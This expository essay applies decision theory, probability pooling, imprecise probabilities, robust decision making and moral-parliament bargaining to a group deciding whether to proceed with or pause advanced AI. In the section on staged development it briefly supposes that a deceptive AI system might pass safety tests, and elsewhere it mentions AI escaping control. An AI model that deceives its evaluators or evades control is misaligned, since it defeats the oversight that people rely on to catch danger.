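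Economists have proposed several weaker principles that try to keep the good cases and exclude the bad ones. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every possible outcome. This restricted principle no longer supports the race. They proved that a group satisfies it exactly when the group's values are a weighted sum of the members' values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The part about probabilities is surprising, since the principle concerns only cases in which people agree. But suppose everyone gives an event a 50% chance. Then nobody minds whether they bet on it or against it, so the group mustn't mind either, and must therefore also give the event a 50% chance. Constraints of this kind together rule out every way of combining the probabilities except a linear pool.

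The no-betting principle of 2014 counts a unanimous preference if there is some single belief that would lead everyone to it, whether or not anyone holds that belief. No such belief exists in the race, because bloc A would need to put the chance that A wins above five-sixths and bloc B would need to put it below one-sixth. The committee's agreement passes the test, however, because the gambler and the sceptic would both want to proceed if the risk were 0.5%. It doesn't matter that the gambler thinks the risk is 80 times as high. The principle therefore excludes bets between members but still allows some agreements that depend on contradictory beliefs.

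*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) takes a stricter test from Billot and Qu. A unanimous preference counts only if each member would keep it after adopting any other member's probabilities. Bloc A would expect −4.4 from racing if it held B's beliefs, and the sceptic would value proceeding at −3 if they used the gambler's 40%, so neither agreement counts.

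| A unanimous preference counts if | Race | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the possible outcomes the same probabilities | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Some single belief would lead everyone to it | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Everyone would keep it with any other member's beliefs | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

These tests assume that people have definite probabilities. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the no-betting principle may be too narrow for people who don't, who would include many of those asked about AI.

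### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Even agreement on the probabilities can mislead. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone who knows the set-up can work out that each drew a white ball and thought the other probably had not. The total is therefore certain to be two, an even number, although both people considered an even number unlikely.

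Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a catastrophe requires the safeguards of two companies to fail, and each safeguard has a 5% chance of failing. If each company has secretly discovered that its own safeguard doesn't work, both will put the risk at 5% and want to proceed, even though their combined evidence shows that both safeguards have failed. Under the restricted principle of 2004, their decision would be acceptable because they agree on the probability. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call such cases "complementary ignorance". The companies could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but no formula that uses only the two estimates of 5% would be guaranteed to correct it.

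Under the restricted principle, as with the linear pool, the result can also depend on whether people learn new information before or after pooling their beliefs. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, describes a duel in which this order changes the decision. Once both men learn that the second doesn't have a better weapon, the duel is worth −0.19 to the group if they revise their beliefs before averaging, and +0.08 if the group revises its earlier average. Dietrich proved that to avoid such reversals and satisfy a very weak version of the Pareto principle, a group must combine values by a weighted sum and beliefs by a geometric pool.

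### Separate principles for beliefs and values

Pivato and Tchouante object to deriving the group's beliefs and values from the same principle. They see no reason to use one theorem to settle both, since what the group should believe is a question about evidence and what it should want is a question of ethics. They propose a separate version of the Pareto principle for each.

To combine values, Pivato and Tchouante use events whose probabilities people agree on even if they agree about little else. Two people who expect very different temperatures next summer will still both give about a one-in-ten chance that the sixth digit after the decimal point of some reading is a 7. Their probabilities get closer as the digit moves further along. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea to explain why people can confidently assign chances to a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it turns.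 Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to options that depend on such events, in the limit where disagreement disappears. They proved that the group's values must then be a weighted sum of the members' values, but that this doesn't constrain the group's beliefs.

In the race, one could ask each bloc how it would feel if such a digit picked the winner, with even digits for A and odd digits for B. Each would give itself a 50% chance, value the race at −2 and prefer the pause. Their answers would show how they weigh winning against losing, unaffected by their confidence about who is ahead.

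To combine beliefs, Pivato and Tchouante use options with only two possible outcomes, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. If people all want to avoid the catastrophe but disagree about which option is safer, their beliefs must differ. When each person has a single probability for every event, respecting unanimous preferences between these options makes the group's probabilities a weighted average of its members' but doesn't determine the group's values. The principle doesn't apply to the race, because the blocs rank the two possible winners in opposite orders.

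### Agreeing to reserve judgement

Some people would rather give a range of probabilities than a single one, and may decline to say which of two options is better. Kurata and Nakamura examine whether a group should respect this too. In their model, a person judges one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in that person's range. They consider the seemingly modest principle that if no member judges X at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either.

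In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one of two possible futures, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other these values are swapped. Both put the chance of the first future between 20% and 80%. At 80% the reform is worth +10 to Ann, and at 20% it is worth +10 to Bob, so neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. Under the principle, the group can't make that judgment either. But the average value of the reform is −20 in both futures, so a group that gives Ann and Bob equal weight has to prefer the status quo.

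The same happens if the two AI blocs agree that A's chance of winning is somewhere between 10% and 90%. Each bloc would benefit from racing at some probability in that range, so neither judges the pause to be at least as good, although racing is worth −2 on average whoever wins. Their beliefs are now identical, but the agreement is still spurious because each relies on a different end of the range. Kurata and Nakamura proved that when people share a range like this and their values are sufficiently diverse, the principle gives weight to only one person's values. The group could better respect everyone's values if its members all agreed on one precise probability.

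The dictatorship disappears if the principle applies only when the members have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake. Suppose Ann and Bob value the reform's outcomes in the same way, and the reform is worthwhile only if the good future has at least a 70% chance. Ann puts that chance between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%, so neither endorses the reform. A group that adopted only Ann's highest figure, 80%, would endorse it. The weaker principle forbids this because it requires the group's range to include, for every way of picking one probability from each member's range, some weighted average of the probabilities picked.

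### Asking about facts and values separately

It is better to ask people separately how likely a catastrophe is and how good or bad the outcomes would be than to ask only whether they want to proceed. Both members of the committee would answer yes to that single question, and nobody would discover why. With separate questions, a group could leave the probabilities to experts and the values to elected representatives or a citizens' assembly, then calculate the policy from the two.

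If the gambler and the sceptic have equal weight, life with safe AI is worth 1.5 and an AI catastrophe −4.5. Proceeding is then better than pausing if the risk is below 10%. The two still disagree about values, but their choice now depends on a question that experts can investigate.

Under this approach, the group may have to reject something that all its members want. If the experts put the risk at 20%, the committee has to pause, even though both its members favour proceeding. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem shows that no way of separating facts from values removes this possibility without a dictator. The members also have to let the group multiply their values by a probability they may consider absurd.

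The procedure also needs a common scale for values, which gives participants a reason to exaggerate. If bloc B reported its gains and losses at more than five times their real size, the procedure would count B's victory as good for the group. The weights would have to limit how much any one participant can gain this way. Separating the questions also doesn't settle how to pool the experts' probabilities. The pooling method made no difference in the race, where every probability leads to the same result, but it can determine what the committee does.

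A more basic difficulty is that people's values often have beliefs hidden in them. Mongin reports what he considers a powerful objection to the ex post approach, that no outcome is really final because each leads to further uncertain consequences. Bloc A may value winning at +1 because it assumes it could control the AI it built. If it had a 20% chance of losing control, and considered that as bad as losing the race (−5), even certain victory would be worth only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. To keep facts and values apart, the group would have to list "wins and keeps control" and "wins and loses control" as different outcomes and ask experts how likely each is. The group could divide those outcomes further, so someone has to decide when the list is detailed enough.

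## Choosing from a range of probabilities

Even a group that has separated facts from values may find its experts' estimates too far apart to average confidently. It could instead keep the whole range, from 0.1% to 90% among the five advisers, and choose between policies without settling on one *p*. Some critics go further and say that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates at all.

### The case against using the numbers

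*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A probability doesn't by itself justify limiting freedom, so a government that acts on one must be able to explain where it came from.

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar cases for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

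A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they understand the physics and can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance, so estimates of AI risk depend on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

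Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could show skill with very small probabilities, so even an excellent record would not justify trusting a forecaster's estimates of them without an explanation. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event, and another who does the same except that they report 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better logarithmic score. With a score based on squared error, it would take around a trillion. A forecaster could therefore report one-in-a-million risks as 1% risks for a whole career without anyone noticing.

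Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and pooling estimates can't remove a bias that most forecasters share. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and help "even if the risk is negligible".

Their doubts about track records fit the tournament's results, which showed no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of catastrophe. Their argument that risk estimates are inflated is weaker, because they set aside possible reasons for underestimation. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, which could have made their risk estimates too low.

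### Declining to use a number

If governments don't restrict AI, companies will continue to develop it. In the advisers' example, continued development is the safer course only if *p* is below 10%. A government that doesn't restrict AI because it trusts none of the estimates therefore acts as if *p* were below 10%.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024) similarly replies that everyone has an implicit model of where the world is heading, including people who refuse to put numbers on it. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI would increase existential risk, and they recommend policies for a range of estimates. She asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. A commenter on their essay wrote that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

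Hickman also defends forecasts of unique events with an example from the forecasting site Metaculus. The community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators still disagreed. The invasion began 13 days later. This shows that a forecast can be useful even when the event has never happened in quite that form, but wars have many more precedents than human extinction does.

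Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of justifying it, whatever *p* is. But people exposed to the risk can appeal to the same principle, since permission to build such systems also rests on a controversial belief that they are safe enough. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that confining powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure, such as a leaked model. That may be right, but it is also a forecast about an unprecedented technology.

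### What evidence supports and what it leaves possible

Lohn agrees that ignorance dominates, but he would ask experts for more numbers, not fewer. He imagines a die with one star, two blank faces and three unseen faces. The evidence supports a star on one of the six faces, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. It rules out a star only on the two blank faces, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers measures ignorance, and reporting only a one-in-three chance of a star hides that gap.

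An expert on AI could likewise divide 100% between support for a catastrophe, support for no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the support for a catastrophe by the total support for both outcomes. An estimate of 25% can therefore express two very different opinions.

| Support for a catastrophe | Support against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
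| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

The concerned and sceptical groups could even agree about the case for catastrophe, despite the 250-fold gap between their estimates. Both might assign it 0.05%, while the sceptics assign 49.95% to the case against and the concerned group only 0.15%. They would then need to discuss why the sceptics feel so reassured.

Combining experts' opinions also requires knowing what they mean by the probability they don't assign to a catastrophe. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the result depends on the method. Dempster's rule, a standard one, gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts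 as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. He accepts that this may not make the answers more accurate. A high Plausibility is a poor reason for alarm by itself, because someone who knows very little will find almost anything plausible. The group still needs a rule for deciding what to do.

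### Worst cases, mixtures and unanimity

Philosophers call a set of probabilities for the same event an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person who holds such a set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions, and the advisers are an actual committee of this kind.

*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2019) uses two urns of black and white balls to explain why someone might want a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A person has seen a million draws from one urn, half of them black, and none from the other. It is natural to give black a 50% chance in both cases and still prefer to bet on the familiar urn. Ordinary expected utility can't justify that preference, but it makes sense if the chance of black in the unfamiliar urn could be anywhere from 25% to 75% and the person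 judges a bet by its worst case.

Under the worst-case rule, the group compares the lowest expected utility of each option. Proceeding is worth 0.1 at the highest estimate and pausing is worth 0.9, so the group pauses.

A less pessimistic group could mix the worst and best cases. If the worst case gets a weight of *α*, proceeding is worth

*α* × 0.1 + (1 − *α*) × 0.999.

This is above 0.9 only if *α* is below about 11%, so a group that weights the two cases equally still pauses. The limit is low because proceeding could gain about 0.1 over pausing but lose 0.8. If life with safe AI were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 61%.

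A third rule is to prefer an option only if it has the higher expected utility under every estimate. The advisers who estimate 0.1% and 90% then block each other, and the rule yields no decision. In practice the group would probably continue with the status quo, which at present means companies keep building AI.

Choosing from a range can also go wrong when decisions come one at a time. The encyclopedia gives a version of an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a coin could have any bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second does the reverse. A group that applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately refuses both, although taking both would guarantee a gain of 5. It might also reject one project that helps only if AI advances quickly and another that helps only if it advances slowly. The group can avoid this mistake by judging whole plans instead of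 separate decisions.

The range should also change as the group learns. If an AI system passes a safety test that divides every adviser's odds of catastrophe by ten, as in the earlier example, the highest estimate falls from 90% to 47%. A second, independent test of the same quality would bring it down to 8%, and the worst-case rule would then favour proceeding. But no test result can lower the estimate of an adviser who is 100% certain of catastrophe. If the range covers everything from 0 to 100%, it stays that wide whatever the tests show, a problem known as belief inertia.

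### Higher stakes and wider ranges

Critics often call the worst-case rule too cautious. Hill points out that someone who uses it with a fixed set of probabilities is as cautious about a $1 bet as about a $1 billion one. In his approach, the higher the stakes, the more confident someone must be in a belief to use it in the decision.

He represents confidence by sets of probabilities, one inside another. The smallest might contain the opinions of leading scientists, a larger one those of all professors, and the largest those of the entire scientific community. A statement that holds for every probability in the largest set deserves high confidence. A "cautiousness coefficient" determines which set to use for each decision, and higher stakes call for larger sets. The group still has to apply a rule to the chosen set, such as the worst-case rule.

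The five advisers might use only the median of 5% to decide whether to permit a small experiment, the range from 1% to 20% for a larger one, and the full range to decide whether to proceed with advanced AI. Because the last decision has the highest stakes, Hill's approach combined with the worst-case rule leads to a pause, just as the ordinary worst-case rule does. The advantage of Hill's approach is that the adviser at 90% would no longer determine the smaller decisions.

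The approach also keeps facts separate from values. Experts would supply the nested sets, and elected representatives would decide how cautious to be given the stakes. Climate scientists already publish something similar. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) gives the example of how much the planet eventually warms after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The best estimate is 3°C, the likely range is 2.5 to 4°C, and scientists have only medium confidence that warming is very likely to be below 5°C. On AI, people would first have to agree whose opinions belong in the smallest set, and that choice could determine the low-stakes decisions.

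### Policies that do tolerably well under every estimate

So far the group has chosen only between proceeding and pausing. Lempert and Popper began developing robust decision making at RAND in the early 1990s, partly for climate change. The method looks for actions that work reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes how analysts use computers to stress-test strategies in a huge number of plausible futures.

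A simple candidate for AI is staged development with a stopping condition. Suppose developers first build a limited system that can't cause a catastrophe itself, and test it. If the tests raise an alarm, the developers stop, which leaves the same 10% risk as a pause. Otherwise they proceed. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly raise an alarm about 20% of safe ones, the total risk is

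*p* × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 × 0.1.

| Estimate of *p* | Proceed | Pause | Staged, tests catch 90% | Staged, tests catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 17% | 50% |

With the better tests, the staged plan is never more than about 7 percentage points riskier than the best option, while pausing can be 10 points riskier and proceeding can be 80 points riskier. The worst-case rule would still favour pausing, because its highest risk is 10%, compared with 17% for the staged plan. The two approaches can therefore recommend different policies.

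The calculation also shows that the advisers should investigate how reliably the tests catch dangerous systems. The adviser who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% would prefer the staged plan to a pause if the tests caught more than about 64% of these systems, while the adviser at 90% would require about 99%. Researchers can study the quality of tests more easily than the probability of catastrophe. But the adviser at 90% may have chosen that number because they expect a deceptive system to pass the tests, and might also doubt that the limited system is harmless or that companies would obey the alarm.

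*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines the philosophical case for "robust satisficing", or settling for an option that is good enough across many futures. One worry is that this still relies on probabilities, because analysts who include a 90% estimate but leave out one of 99.99% presumably consider the second too unlikely to matter. The standard for "good enough" also needs defending, since few people would call a 17% chance of catastrophe tolerable in itself.

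Some policies seem useful under almost any estimate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, whistleblower protection and better defences against known dangers. *Radical Optionality* (2026) argues that governments should preserve their options because they are so uncertain about what transformative AI will do. All five advisers could support such measures whether they wanted to proceed or pause, so agreeing on them wouldn't settle that choice. Other policies can't satisfy everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open releases of AI models to spread defences, but acknowledge that promoting open releases might make a superintelligence harder to control.

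### Setting the range and finding the cautious side

The worst-case rule gives the most pessimistic member great influence, no matter how few others share their view. If 95 more advisers joined the group and all put *p* at 0.1%, the mean would drop from 23.2% to 1.3%, but the worst case would still be 90% and the group would still pause. The most pessimistic member may have noticed a danger that the other 99 missed, so the group should examine their evidence, but the rule doesn't require this.

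Somebody also has to decide which estimates count. Leaving out the advisers at 0.1% and 90% doesn't change the decision, since the highest remaining estimate is 20%, but leaving out the two highest estimates does change it. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the superforecasters put extinction by AI at no more than 1%, while the middle half of the AI experts went up to 12%. If the group used these estimates as *p*, under the worst-case rule it would proceed with the first range and pause with the second. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) distinguishes ordinary gaps in knowledge from a deeper ignorance in which nobody can meaningfully specify even a plausible range. If AI risk is of the second kind, the ends of any range depend more on whom the organisers asked than on how dangerous AI is.

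When both options are dangerous, it is unclear which one is cautious. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of soon developing a technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precautions. The case for research is strong, but it is less clear that a pause is the right precaution. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence and lists the harm that a mistake in either direction could do. Countries that refuse to sign and continue might cause human extinction, while a country that halts might lose medical, scientific and economic benefits and fall behind others that don't comply.

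Extinction is the worse of these outcomes, but a pause could also end in catastrophe. Suppose a sixth adviser thinks a catastrophic nuclear or biological war is almost inevitable without advanced AI, and puts the risk of pausing at 95%. That exceeds the 90% worst case for proceeding, so the rule that favoured a pause now favours going ahead. Pausing seemed cautious only because all five original advisers put its risk at 10%.

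## Parliaments of worldviews, bargaining and proportional shares

Under the worst-case rule, a single adviser can decide for all five, and under majority rule, the two who want to pause have no influence. A group could instead give each worldview (a set of beliefs about risk and values that together support a policy) a share of the influence, and let the people who hold them bargain. Philosophers developed most of the methods for doing this to address a different problem, in which one person can't decide which moral theory is right.

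### A parliament in one person's head

Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to egoism, the theory that people should serve only their own interests, and a 10% chance to total utilitarianism, the theory that they should maximise the world's total happiness. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) suggested that this person imagine a parliament in which egoism has 90% of the delegates and utilitarianism has 10%. The delegates bargain over many issues and then vote, and the person does what they decide. The utilitarian delegates can give way on most issues to win the few they care about most, so the person might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks. Bostrom, who was working on the idea with the philosopher Toby Ord, called it a kind of metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

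The main rival method is to maximise expected moral value, which means multiplying an act's value under each theory by one's credence in that theory and summing the results. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out two problems. There is no accepted way to compare amounts of value across theories, and a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the sum even if it is very unlikely to be true. Suppose a person gives 99% credence to a view that counts only the eight billion people now alive, and 1% to a view that also counts 10^16 future people. Measured in lives, the unlikely view has over 12,000 times as much weight in the sum, though it would have only one seat in a parliament of 100 delegates.

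Newberry and Ord illustrate the bargaining with a diner, Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a strict ban on pork. Kira would order the pie if she followed her favourite theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. In the parliament, though, 60 of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine and nobody strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly agree on curry. They admit that the example is too sparse for a formal verdict, and without a theory of bargaining, the parliament's decision depends on which deal seems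 plausible to the person imagining it.

### A lottery that the delegates only believe in

Bostrom's sketch and Newberry and Ord's version both have the delegates expect a lottery, because a bloc with 51% of the delegates would have no reason to bargain if the majority always won. In this lottery, called proportional chances voting, each delegate votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority then gains by offering a small party a compromise, because the small party's favourite option might otherwise win.

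If the five advisers voted sincerely between proceeding and pausing, a lottery weighted by votes would give proceeding a 60% chance of winning. In the moral parliament, delegates bargain and vote as if such a lottery will decide the outcome. *Moral uncertainty* specifies that, "unbeknownst to the delegates", the option with the most votes wins, so the group would proceed. This keeps the incentive to compromise and avoids the risk that an almost universally unpopular option wins by luck. An author can stipulate that imaginary delegates never find out, but Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real parliamentarians would see through the deception, at least over time.

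A group of real people therefore has to run the lottery or do without its benefits. The prospect of a real lottery can give people who disagree a common reason to compromise and avoid the draw. They could compromise on the staged plan from the earlier example, in which developers test a limited system and stop if the tests indicate danger. The table gives the total risk of catastrophe under each adviser's estimate, assuming the tests catch 90% of dangerous systems.

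| Adviser's estimate of *p* | Better of proceeding and pausing | Lottery with a 60% chance of proceeding | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 7% | 3% |
| 20% | 10% | 16% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 58% | 17% |

All five advisers prefer the staged plan to the lottery, even though they disagree about *p* by a factor of 900. They would still prefer it if the tests caught only half of the dangerous systems. If the staged plan were on the ballot and everyone voted for their favourite, proceeding and the staged plan would each have a 40% chance, and pausing would have a 20% chance. Even then, every adviser would expect a lower risk if all five agreed to vote for the staged plan.

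In this case, majority rule would also have chosen the staged plan, which beats proceeding by three votes to two and pausing by four to one. The lottery makes a difference when a firm majority shares a first choice. If the middle adviser's estimate were 2% instead of 5%, three advisers would prefer to proceed at once, and under majority rule they could ignore the other two. Under a real lottery, those three would face a 40% chance of a pause, which they consider riskier, so they would still accept the staged plan.

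The agreement also has to bind the advisers. Once the other four have promised to vote for the staged plan, the adviser at 0.1% can break their own promise and vote to proceed, which they estimate would lower the risk from 2% to 1.6%. The adviser at 90% has a similar reason to vote for a pause, so the deal could fail if the ballot is secret.

### Bargaining by formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and work out the bargain mathematically. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargains between people. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if no agreement is reached. For every possible deal *a*, one takes the amount by which each party's utility *u* exceeds its value *d* at the disagreement point, raises it to the power of that party's weight *w*, and multiplies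 the results:

(u₁(a) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^wₙ

The parties choose the deal for which this product is largest. In one person's parliament, the weights are the credences in the theories.

Suppose a $10 million research fund must be divided between a camp that cares only about AI safety, with a weight of 0.3, and a camp that cares only about medical uses of AI, with a weight of 0.7. Each camp's utility rises linearly with the money it receives, and neither gets anything without a deal. If *x* is the share for safety, the weighted product of their utilities is proportional to *x*^0.3 × (1 − *x*)^0.7. This is largest when 0.3/*x* = 0.7/(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.3, and the fund pays $3 million for safety and $7 million for medicine.

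The split changes if one camp can do better without a deal. In this linear example, each camp first gets what it would get without a deal, and the camps then divide the rest in proportion to their weights.

| What the camps get without a deal | Safety | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either | $3 million | $7 million |
| $4 million for medicine | $1.8 million | $8.2 million |
| $4 million for safety | $5.8 million | $4.2 million |

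With $4 million guaranteed, the camp with less than a third of the weight ends up with most of the money.

In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is roughly what would happen if the parties walked out. Bargaining between moral theories has no natural equivalent, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose one. They suggest three candidates without settling on any of them: the worst available result for each theory, a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence, or something external such as doing nothing.

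The choice of disagreement point matters when utilities aren't linear. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose the health theory's utility is the square root of the share spent on health, so that a guaranteed 36% of the money is as good as a 60% chance of all of it, while the other theory's utility is linear. The Nash solution gives health about 50% of the money if the disagreement point is a lottery, and about 43% if it is the worst result for each theory. Health gets less than 60% in both cases because its delegates would accept much less to avoid the risk of getting nothing. People who dread a breakdown in talks about AI could lose out in the same way.

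### Shares in proportion to credence

Another approach is to give each theory its own share of the money at the start. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops this into the Moral Marketplace Theory, an idea that Plant had explored earlier in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). An imaginary representative of each theory receives money in proportion to the donor's credence in that theory and can spend it alone or trade. At the disagreement point, each representative spends their own share as they think best. Lloyd's donor would therefore give exactly 60% to health and 40% to future generations, whatever the shape of the utilities, because any other division would be worse for one of the representatives.

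Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, already does something similar under the name "worldview diversification". Kaczmarek and colleagues describe it as dividing its credence between worldviews that differ on both moral and factual questions, then allocating some resources to each. They find its stated rationale somewhat imprecise, and know of no earlier theory of moral uncertainty that supports splitting money in strict proportion to credence.

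Maximising expected moral value usually doesn't support splitting a budget between worldviews. Suppose a donor gives 60% credence to a theory on which a dollar for deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% to a theory on which the reverse is true. Moving any dollar from soup kitchens to pills then has a small positive expected value, so the donor should give everything to deworming.

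Proportional shares can also waste money, and trade can prevent this. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, one theory favours a charity that helps people have children, and the other favours a charity that provides contraception. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of the money spent on fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the two theories value the result at

10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*.

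If each representative spends half the money on their favourite charity, the effects cancel out and the result is worth zero under both theories. If they agree to spend everything on malaria nets, the result is worth 3 under both. Similarly, two donors who disagree about AI could jointly pay to protect AI models from theft, instead of one paying to lobby for new data centres and the other against them.

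### From credences to seats

A group that uses these methods to decide about AI needs a new way to allocate seats. Kira can base them on how likely she thinks each theory is to be right, but five advisers each have a different answer. The group could allocate seats by headcount, by a measure of expertise, or by the advisers' pooled credence in each worldview.

| Basis for the seats | Share for proceeding | Share for pausing |
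|---|---|---|
| One seat for each adviser | 60% | 40% |
| Double weight for the advisers at 20% and 90% | 43% | 57% |
| Average credence in each worldview | 54% | 46% |

Allocating seats by headcount treats the advisers as equals. This is easy to defend if they represent people who will all have to live with the decision, but harder if somebody picked them for their views or if many of them rely on the same argument. A parliament drawn from the leaders surveyed at the Summit on Existential Security would divide its seats very differently from one drawn from superforecasters, and a headcount alone can't show which has the better claim.

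Giving experts more seats makes sense if they know more about the question. The table gives double weight to the advisers who estimate 20% and 90%, on the assumption that they did better on a test. But expertise is a reason to give someone more influence over factual judgments, and a worldview also includes values.

Pooled credence comes closest to the original idea. Each adviser says how likely it is that the case for pausing is right, and the group averages the answers. The table assumes answers of 5%, 10%, 40%, 80% and 95%, which average 46%. Their geometric pool is 44%, so the choice of formula matters much less than it did for *p*. Unlike a headcount, this method takes account of people's doubts about their own positions. But it assumes that a worldview can be right or wrong like a forecast, which people who consider values a matter of taste will reject.

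New evidence should also change how seats are divided. If an AI system passes the safety test from the earlier example, everyone's odds of catastrophe are divided by ten. The adviser who estimated 20% now estimates about 2.4% and switches sides, so proceeding gets 80% of the seats under a headcount. But members who predicted the result should arguably gain influence too, as they do when a group revises its linear pool, and under a headcount they don't.

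Newberry and Ord's delegates disagree about morality, not about how likely an AI system is to escape control. When delegates also disagree about facts, a deal can be a disguised bet. For example, the optimists might promise to stop for good if a certain warning sign appears because they are sure it won't, and the pessimists might accept because they are sure it will. This is another case of spurious unanimity. The staged plan is less vulnerable to this objection because advisers with estimates between the extremes also prefer it to the lottery.

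A group could avoid most of these bets by pooling its probabilities first and giving seats only to values. Suppose one-third of the delegates accept Bostrom's calculation, which counts only existing people, and would proceed at a risk of up to 97%. Another third would proceed if *p* is below 10%, and the rest refuse to cause any risk above 2%. Two-thirds of the delegates then vote to proceed if the group uses the geometric pool of 6.1%, but two-thirds vote to pause if it uses the mean of 23.2%. This method separates probabilities from values more clearly, but the group still has to choose a pooling formula.

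### When the choice can't be split

A fund can spend 30% of its money on safety, but nobody can build 30% of a superintelligence and get 30% of the benefits and risks. Having 60% of the world's developers proceed while 40% paused wouldn't work either, because everyone would be exposed to the systems that the 60% built.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a similar case, in which 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other values a canary a quarter as much as a giraffe. There are enough bricks to block one shaft and save the animals in it, but using half the bricks on each shaft would wash debris into both and kill every animal. Leaving both shafts open would save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries.

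| | Equal value | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Partly block both shafts | 0 | 0 |
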